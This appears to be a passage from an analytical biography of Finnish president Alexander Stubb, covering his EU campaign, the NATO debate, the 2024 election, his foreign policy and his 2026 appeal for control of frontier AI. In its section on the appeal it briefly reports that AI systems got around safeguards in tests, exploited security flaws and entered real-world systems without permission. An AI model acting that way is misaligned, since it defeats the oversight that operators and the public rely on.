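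Stubb also commented on artificial intelligence, complaining that the world's top 20 technology firms were all American or Chinese. He wanted more investment in education, research and 5G networks. He called the EU a "regulatory superpower" that could lead in setting international rules for AI and robots. "Better to be a rule-maker, rather than a rule-taker", he wrote, in the passage Heitz quotes. Buthion adds that Stubb wanted those rules to reflect European values, stressed the protection of personal data, and proposed an EU security strategy for AI.

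The idea behind this was reasonable, because foreign companies that want European customers have to follow European rules, and it can be cheaper for them to apply the same rules everywhere. The EU's data protection law had come into force that May and was already having some of this effect. But Stubb did not say what the AI rules should require. His concerns were competitiveness, privacy and Europe's influence, and the programme did not raise the possibility that people might lose control of AI systems.

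The EPP voted in Helsinki on 8 November. Weber won 492 of the 619 valid votes, according to the European People's Party's *Manfred Weber elected as EPP candidate* (2018), and Stubb won the other 127 (about 21%). The Independent reported that all the party's sitting heads of state and government supported Weber. That must mean only leaders inside the EU, because Erna Solberg, then prime minister of Norway, had signed the endorsement of Stubb. With nearly every leader and most national parties committed to Weber, a better campaign by Stubb would probably have made little difference.

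After the 2019 election, EU leaders passed over all the lead candidates, including Weber, and proposed Ursula von der Leyen, the German defence minister, as Commission president. Parliament narrowly approved her.

### The school in Florence

In May 2020, Stubb became professor and director of the School of Transnational Governance at the European University Institute, a postgraduate institution in Florence that European governments set up in the 1970s. The school teaches people who make or influence public policy, including officials, politicians, journalists and staff of non-governmental organisations.

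"Transnational governance" means making and applying rules across borders with participants other than national governments. For example, ICANN, a private non-profit organisation in California, coordinates the internet's domain name system. Engineers, companies and users take part in ICANN's decisions, and governments mainly advise.

In diplomacy between states, by contrast, governments negotiate with one another and each can refuse to be bound. Stubb had seen the drawback in 2008, when Russia's refusal was enough to close the OSCE mission in Georgia. Transnational arrangements can avoid some vetoes and bring in technical experts. But they are of little use against an army, and they are hard to hold accountable because voters cannot remove the people who run a body like ICANN.

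The school was about three years old when Stubb arrived, and its master's programme was just starting, so his task was mainly to establish it. He directed the school, taught there and became its most visible representative, with regular videos on its YouTube channel. Others had designed much of what it offered before he came, so his contribution is hard to separate from theirs. He took leave in October 2023 to campaign for the presidency.

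From 2020 to 2024, he also sat on the international advisory board of the European Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA), a group of members who commission studies on new technologies for their colleagues. Parliament was negotiating the EU's AI Act for much of this period, and the role kept Stubb in touch with artificial intelligence, a subject he had raised in 2018.

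### The invasion of Ukraine and NATO membership

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 ended the Finnish debate on military non-alignment within a few months. Public support for joining NATO had long been well below half, but it passed 50% within days of the invasion and reached about three-quarters by May, when Finland and Sweden applied together. Turkey and Hungary delayed their approval, and Finland joined on 4 April 2023, almost a year before Sweden.

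This made Stubb's early case for membership, which had once seemed provocative, look farsighted. It also made his kind of experience more relevant, because the next president would have to settle Finland into the alliance during a war in Europe. Stubb has said that the invasion made him reconsider Finnish politics.

Stubb's record on Russia was mixed. He had expected trade to encourage peace, and his government had backed the Hanhikivi nuclear plant, which was to have a Russian reactor. The plant's developer, Fennovoima, cancelled the reactor contract in May 2022. Stubb also took no part in Finland's accession to NATO. Pekka Haavisto of the Greens, who became his main opponent for the presidency, signed the application as foreign minister.

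### The 2024 campaign

President Sauli Niinistö, who was very popular, had served the maximum two terms. The National Coalition Party's board asked Stubb to stand on 14 August 2023, and he accepted two days later. In a poll for the broadcaster Yle that May, 5% had named him as their choice for president, against 28% for Haavisto and 15% for Olli Rehn, the governor of the Bank of Finland. The poll somewhat understates Stubb's support because his party had not yet chosen a candidate.

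Haavisto had run twice before, finishing second to Niinistö both times. He had worked for the UN and been a minister in Stubb's government in 2014, until the Greens left it. He and Stubb agreed on the main questions, supporting NATO membership, military aid to Ukraine and a hard line towards Moscow. Both also accepted the closure of the border with Russia after migrants began arriving in numbers that Finland believed Russia had arranged.

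Stubb and Haavisto differed most clearly on nuclear weapons, which Finnish law bans from the country. Stubb wanted Finland to take a full part in NATO's nuclear deterrent and was willing to let allies carry the weapons through Finnish territory, while Haavisto wanted to keep them out. Stubb argued that Finland should not exclude itself in advance from any part of the protection it had joined NATO to get. The argument for Haavisto's position was that the deterrent already covered Finland without weapons on its soil, and that allowing them in could raise tension with Russia for little gain. Norway and Denmark have long kept nuclear weapons out in peacetime as NATO members, which suggests that Haavisto's policy was at least workable.

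Stubb and Haavisto differed less on Russia. Stubb supported the idea of revoking the Finnish citizenship of people who were also Russian citizens. Haavisto worried that the dispute at the border was adding to hostile talk about asylum seekers.

Haavisto was a quiet conciliator, while Stubb was quick and talkative but now promised to seek consensus in foreign policy. A wave of strikes against Prime Minister Orpo's labour reforms tested them both. Haavisto said he would try to bring the sides together behind the scenes. Many union members remembered Stubb for a fist bump, and he sensibly kept his distance from his own party's position, saying that a president should not interfere in the labour market.

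Nine candidates stood in the first round on 28 January 2024. Stubb won 27.2% of the vote and Haavisto 25.8%, ahead of Jussi Halla-aho of the Finns Party with 19.0% and Rehn with 15.3%. In the runoff on 11 February, Stubb won by 1,575,444 votes to 1,476,634, or 51.6% to 48.4%. The margin of 98,810 votes was the smallest since Finland began electing its president directly in 1994.

### Explanations for the result

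The war is the most common explanation for Stubb's return. It explains why he could become a serious candidate better than why he beat Haavisto, who had as much foreign policy experience and had signed the NATO application himself.

Party loyalties explain more of the runoff result. Haavisto and the other two candidates on the left, Li Andersson and Jutta Urpilainen, had won about 35% between them in the first round. Most of the remaining voters had chosen someone from the centre or the right, and Stubb was the natural second choice for many of them. Haavisto did well to reach 48.4%, since he must have won over many voters from outside the left.

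Halla-aho's supporters had particular reasons to oppose Haavisto. As foreign minister, he had worked to bring home Finnish children and their mothers from al-Hol, a Syrian camp that held families of Islamic State fighters. Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee later found that he had acted unlawfully in trying to move an official who resisted his plans, though it did not recommend prosecution. Some commentators also thought he lost votes to prejudice, as he would have been Finland's first openly gay president. The race was close enough that either factor could have decided it, but their effects are hard to separate because the voters most likely to object to his sexuality often disliked his politics too.

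Stubb's campaign also spent more, 2.7 million euros to Haavisto's 1.9 million. The extra spending may have mattered most early on, when Stubb had to reintroduce himself after six years abroad, but by the runoff almost every voter knew both men.

The president's duties probably helped Stubb more than the money did. Voters had turned against him when he was cutting budgets, but a president does not set taxes or benefits. His languages, foreign contacts and readiness to speak his mind had done little for him as finance minister, but they were useful qualifications for a head of state who would work mainly with allies.

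## President since 2024: foreign policy and the call for control of AI

Russia's war in Ukraine has taken up much of Stubb's time as president. He calls his approach to foreign policy "values-based realism". In September 2026, he and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched an appeal for control of frontier AI models, the most capable general models at a given time.

### Values-based realism

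*The West's Last Chance* (Stubb, 2026), in the American journal *Foreign Affairs*, defined values-based realism as a commitment to freedom, fundamental rights and international rules that also respects the diversity of the world's cultures and histories. In practice, Western countries would keep their values but work with governments that do not share them. Stubb made the same argument at greater length in his book *The Triangle of Power* (2026).

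Stubb contrasts this with two earlier periods of Finnish policy. During the Cold War, Finland practised "pragmatic realism", keeping its independence from the Soviet Union but giving up some sovereignty and staying out of Western organisations. Its policy after the Cold War was "values-based idealism", the belief that Western values would become the norm everywhere. Finland joined the EU in that period but stayed out of NATO, which Stubb calls a serious mistake. He says he has been an avid advocate of membership for 30 years. This fairly describes his opinion, though in 2008 he thought it was too early to decide.

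He argues that the post-Cold War order is over and that the West is partly responsible. The West neglected its own values after the attacks of 11 September 2001, its interventions in Afghanistan and Iraq failed, and the 2008 financial crisis damaged the reputation of its economic model. Russia then invaded Ukraine while holding a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, the body meant to preserve peace. According to a review of the book, UTS's *Finland's president Alexander Stubb has some ideas to save the international order* (2026), Stubb also blames the West for giving other nations too little power.

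In his account, three groups of states now compete:

- The global West has about 50 members, mostly democracies with market economies, and the United States has traditionally led it.
- The global East has about 25, led by China and including Russia, Iran and North Korea.
- The global South has about 125, among them India, Brazil, Nigeria and South Africa.

Stubb thinks the global South will decide what comes next, because the other two groups need its support. He expects the outcome to be decided in the next five to ten years and to last for decades.

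Stubb wants multilateralism, in which common rules and institutions bind large and small states equally. He fears the alternative, multipolarity, in which a few strong powers make deals with one another. He illustrates the difference with two conferences. At Yalta in 1945, the leaders of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union divided Europe into spheres of influence. At Helsinki in 1975, 35 states agreed on principles that applied to all of them. Finland, with fewer than six million people, has an obvious interest in the Helsinki model, since it would rarely be included in talks like those at Yalta. In his *Statement by President of the Republic of Finland, Alexander Stubb* (2025) at the UN, he said that a smaller country draws its power from its capacity to cooperate.

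The three groups are a rough guide at best. Bergman (2026), in *Values-based Realism and Rebalancing Power in Three Points*, objected that the global South is not a single bloc and that its members have very different views of the West. A group that does not act together cannot really cast a deciding vote. Stubb's argument still holds if he means that many governments will each choose, but then the West needs many separate policies to win them over.

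Kishore Mahbubani, a former Singaporean diplomat, agreed with many of Stubb's conclusions but doubted that the West would act on them. In *The Dream Palace of the West*, Mahbubani (2026) wrote that people in the global South do not generally see China and Russia as threats, and that European leaders lost moral standing by condemning the killing of civilians in Ukraine while staying mostly silent about Gaza. He also argued that NATO's expansion helped provoke the invasion of Ukraine. Mahbubani's point about double standards is strong, and Stubb himself warns against them. The argument about NATO is harder to accept from a Finnish perspective, because it would give Russia a say over which alliances its neighbours may join.

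*Finland's Globalist President Lectures the United States About a New World Order*, a reply in the conservative American magazine The American Spectator, dismissed the article as an academic lecture. Stubb does concede that the United States may not want to preserve the order it built, and he leaves the task of persuading it to the rest of the West.

The larger difficulty is that values-based realism includes no rule for choosing between values when they conflict. Stubb calls some values non-negotiable, including human rights, the protection of minorities, democracy and the rule of law, but he also accepts that security will sometimes make it impossible to follow liberal ideals strictly. He asks whether a country should buy weapons from a state that violates international law, or fund a dictatorship that fights terrorism, but does not answer. It is probably better to read the idea as a description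 of how he makes decisions than as a rule that others could follow.

### Reforming the UN Security Council

The Security Council has 15 members. China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States sit permanently, and each can veto a decision. Stubb has proposed three changes in the *Foreign Affairs* article and in speeches at the UN:

- at least five new permanent seats: two for Africa, two for Asia and one for Latin America
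- an end to the veto
- suspension of any Council member that violates the UN Charter

In the article, Stubb proposed that the offending state lose its UN membership for a time, but in his UN speech of 22 September 2026 he proposed that it lose its voting rights, according to Federalna's *Stubb pozvao na reformu UN-a* (2026).

There is a good case for the new seats, since Africa and Latin America have no permanent member. The procedure is the main obstacle. Two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members, must ratify a change to the Charter, so each of the five would have to agree to give up its own veto. Stubb suggests that the General Assembly, where every state has one vote, could decide on suspension. Under the present Charter, it can suspend a member only on the Security Council's recommendation, which Russia could veto.

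Abolishing the veto might also lead a great power to ignore the Council or leave the UN, a risk that Stubb does not discuss. The great powers joined partly because the UN could not act against them. His own preferred model, the Helsinki conference, makes blocking even easier because it worked by consensus, so any participant could stop a decision. The OSCE, which grew out of the conference, kept that rule, and Russia used it to close the mission in Georgia.

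Mahbubani proposed another formula, with seven permanent members, seven semi-permanent seats rotating among the next 28 most influential countries, and seven seats for everyone else. Britain would give its place to India, while France and Germany would jointly represent the EU. The United States, Russia and China would lose less under this plan than under Stubb's, but Britain and France would lose more, and either could block it.

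### Leaving the landmine treaty

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel landmines, which kill and injure civilians long after wars end. Finland joined in 2012, when Stubb was a minister. In April 2025, he and the government announced that Finland would leave. Parliament approved the withdrawal in June by a large majority, and it took effect in January 2026. Poland and the three Baltic states also left.

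Stubb defended Finland's withdrawal from the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines, arguing that Finland shares a border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia, an aggressive state that never joined the treaty and uses mines in Ukraine. He promised that Finland would use mines responsibly. The timing also had a legal reason. A country that is at war when its six-month notice runs out remains bound until the war ends, so Finland had to withdraw in peacetime to be free to use mines in a war.

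Opponents, including the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, replied that no mine can distinguish a soldier from a child, and that a treaty protects few people if states leave when they feel threatened. Finland's departure also makes it harder to ask other states to keep rules they find inconvenient. Stubb's position is defensible, since Finland followed the treaty's exit procedure and broke no promise. But the withdrawal is the clearest evidence that he ranks territorial defence above a humanitarian rule when the two conflict.

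### Trump and Ukraine

Stubb visited Trump in Florida on 29 March 2025 and played golf with him. He talked to Trump about Ukraine and suggested 20 April as a deadline for a full ceasefire. The date passed without one, but Trump became more critical of Vladimir Putin in public immediately after the visit. Stubb and Trump stayed in frequent contact by phone and text message.

On 18 August 2025, three days after Trump met Putin in Alaska, Stubb went to the White House with President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine. The other European guests were the leaders of Germany, France, Britain and Italy and the heads of NATO and the European Commission. Finland's population and economy are too small to normally earn it a place in this group, so Stubb was probably included because of his personal relationship with Trump.

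At the meeting, Stubb said that Finland had found a solution in 1944 and that he was sure one could be found for Ukraine in 2025. The comparison was awkward because Finland had kept its independence but lost about a tenth of its territory and had to limit its foreign policy for decades. In *Foreign Affairs*, Stubb rejected a similar settlement for Ukraine because it would surrender sovereignty and territory.

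Stubb has taken a demanding public position on the terms of peace. He told The Guardian, in *Security Guarantees for Ukraine Require Readiness to Fight Russia, Says Finland’s President* (2025), that European countries giving Ukraine security guarantees would have to fight Russia if it attacked again. He argued that a guarantee deters only if it is plausible, and that Europe needed an "American backstop" to make it so. His plan for Ukraine therefore depends on American help, which is why he puts so much effort into Trump.

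The relationship brought Finland a more concrete result in October 2025, when Trump and Stubb signed an icebreaker agreement in Washington. The US Coast Guard planned to acquire up to 11 icebreakers, four built in Finland and the rest in the United States with Finnish expertise. American law normally requires Coast Guard ships to be built in the United States, so Trump had to make an exception on national security grounds. Finland would have had a strong case even without the presidents' friendship, because its shipyards build icebreakers faster and more cheaply than American ones.

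Many journalists have called Stubb a "Trump whisperer" and credited him with more influence in Washington than any previous Finnish president had. Stubb has described himself more modestly as a go-between who would be content if Trump accepted one idea in ten. Sceptics warn that such influence depends on Trump's mood and could end suddenly.

Events in January 2026 supported the sceptics. Trump wanted to acquire Greenland, a self-governing part of Denmark, and threatened tariffs on eight European countries that had sent military personnel there, including Finland. Støre texted Trump on behalf of himself and Stubb to try to calm the dispute, and Trump replied by complaining that he had not received the Nobel Peace Prize. Trump dropped the tariff threat within days, after talks with NATO's secretary general. Stubb's friendship with Trump had not prevented the threat against Finland, though it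 may have helped to keep communication open.

Stubb's access has not ended the war either. He had come straight from Ukraine when he addressed Finland's ambassadors in August 2026. In *Speech by President of the Republic of Finland Alexander Stubb* (2026), he reported Zelensky's message that Ukraine needed support for air defence, energy supply and financing.

### The call for control of frontier AI

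Stubb and Støre published their appeal on 21 September 2026, at the start of the UN General Assembly's main week. Twenty-two leaders had signed it, including the two of them. One was European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, and the other 21 came from 20 countries. Finland had two signatories, Stubb and Prime Minister Petteri Orpo.

The appeal grew out of informal contacts between leaders. Støre told the Wall Street Journal that he texted Canadian prime minister Mark Carney and had an answer within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in" (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026, *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*).

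*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (Office of the President of Finland, 2026) states that AI could improve lives, advance science and strengthen economies. But its signatories point out that AI systems have recently got around safeguards in tests, exploited security flaws and entered real-world systems without permission. They also cite warnings from scientists and company executives that development could outpace the ability to manage the risks. They conclude that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control, and that stronger oversight must not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits.

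They make three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region can obtain scientific expertise and trusted evaluations.
- UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI reaches agreed levels of capability.

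In the Finnish press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (Office of the President of Finland, 2026), Stubb said that people should be in the driver's seat. "We can compete, cooperate or retreat", he said, and the right option was to cooperate. In the Norwegian version, quoted in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026), the third option was to slow development down. The difference is important because many people who worry about AI want a slowdown. Støre said that development must proceed at a pace that lets people keep control. The joint text does not ask anyone to slow down, which presumably made it easier to sign.

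This was a large change from Stubb's 2018 campaign, when he discussed AI in terms of competitiveness, privacy and European influence. The list of signatories also fits values-based realism, since it includes Kenya and South Africa, which he counts in the global South, and Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, which are not democracies. Stubb was due to chair a discussion on the use of AI that week with President William Ruto of Kenya, according to the Office of the President of Finland (*President Stubb to attend the UN General Assembly in New York*, 2026).

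### Objections to the call

The call is not binding. Its signatories ask companies for "mandatory" testing, but companies can later change their own policies, so only a law could make testing mandatory in any useful sense. The request to governments does not mention a law. The signatories propose only to "explore" the institution, and its power in a crisis would be limited to convening a meeting.

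The countries that matter most had also not signed by the next day: the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The British and French absences may mean little, since Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to broker his own agreement and France soon hosted one. The American absence is more serious because Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI that same week. Nothing suggests that Stubb's friendship with him made a difference on this subject.

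When the Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what an appeal changes, he conceded that the question was fair. He said governments had little choice but to use every diplomatic tool, because a few companies in a few countries control the leading research. His answer is reasonable but understates what some signatories can do. The EU already requires developers who offer the most powerful models in Europe to evaluate them and report serious incidents. If EU members and the other signatories demanded the same tests as a condition of sale, American companies would have a reason to comply whatever their own government thought.

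The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, wanted governments to go further. In *We must pressure AI companies*, the institute's response to the call, Brakel (2026) counted the proposed international institution among "excellent first steps" but asked for independent, binding oversight. He wanted countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, until research had made it safe. He also wanted investment in hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China, and warned governments not to shield companies from legal liability in return for cooperation.

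Four days earlier, in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, his colleague Anthony Aguirre (2026) had proposed measures that national governments could take immediately: licences for AI systems, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, and a market ban on companies that fail basic safety requirements.

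Brakel overstated the call's novelty in saying that heads of state had now recognised for the first time that companies cannot manage the risks alone. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, had already agreed at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023 that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm and that governments should cooperate on the risks. Stubb and Støre had fewer and less powerful supporters, but they asked for more, especially on verification. The institute's demands would do more to control AI than theirs, but far fewer than 20 countries would probably have supported a text containing them.

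### Paris, Barbados and Google

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Stubb joined by video, according to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026). Finland signed the call, along with France, Norway, Canada, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, also signed, promising outside testing and ways to shut their systems down. Stubb and Støre's declaration had not secured commitments from developers.

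The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) names Stubb and Støre's September appeal as one of several efforts that laid the groundwork, along with the G7's Hiroshima process, company commitments made in Seoul and a UN Security Council meeting. Five of the six countries that joined the Paris Call had signed the appeal, which suggests some continuity, but 15 of the appeal's 20 original signatory countries did not join.

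The Paris Call has similar weaknesses. The United States and China did not sign it, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. The call sets no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, complained that it was too weak, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026).

A UN special summit on AI safety followed in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November. Finland's minister of transport and communications, Lulu Ranne, said that the summit had heeded the September appeal, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. Finland was one of the two countries that launched the appeal, so her remark is weak evidence of its influence. The main message her ministry took from the summit was that AI should be well governed and centred on people, with its benefits shared more evenly, which many governments could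 have agreed to without the appeal.

Stubb has also welcomed Google's plan to invest $15 billion in Finland. This is consistent with the appeal, whose signatories want both the economic benefits of AI and control over it. But Google develops frontier models and did not sign the Paris Call. Finland would need to be willing to enforce testing rules on Google, and its hope for the investment gives it a reason to be lenient.
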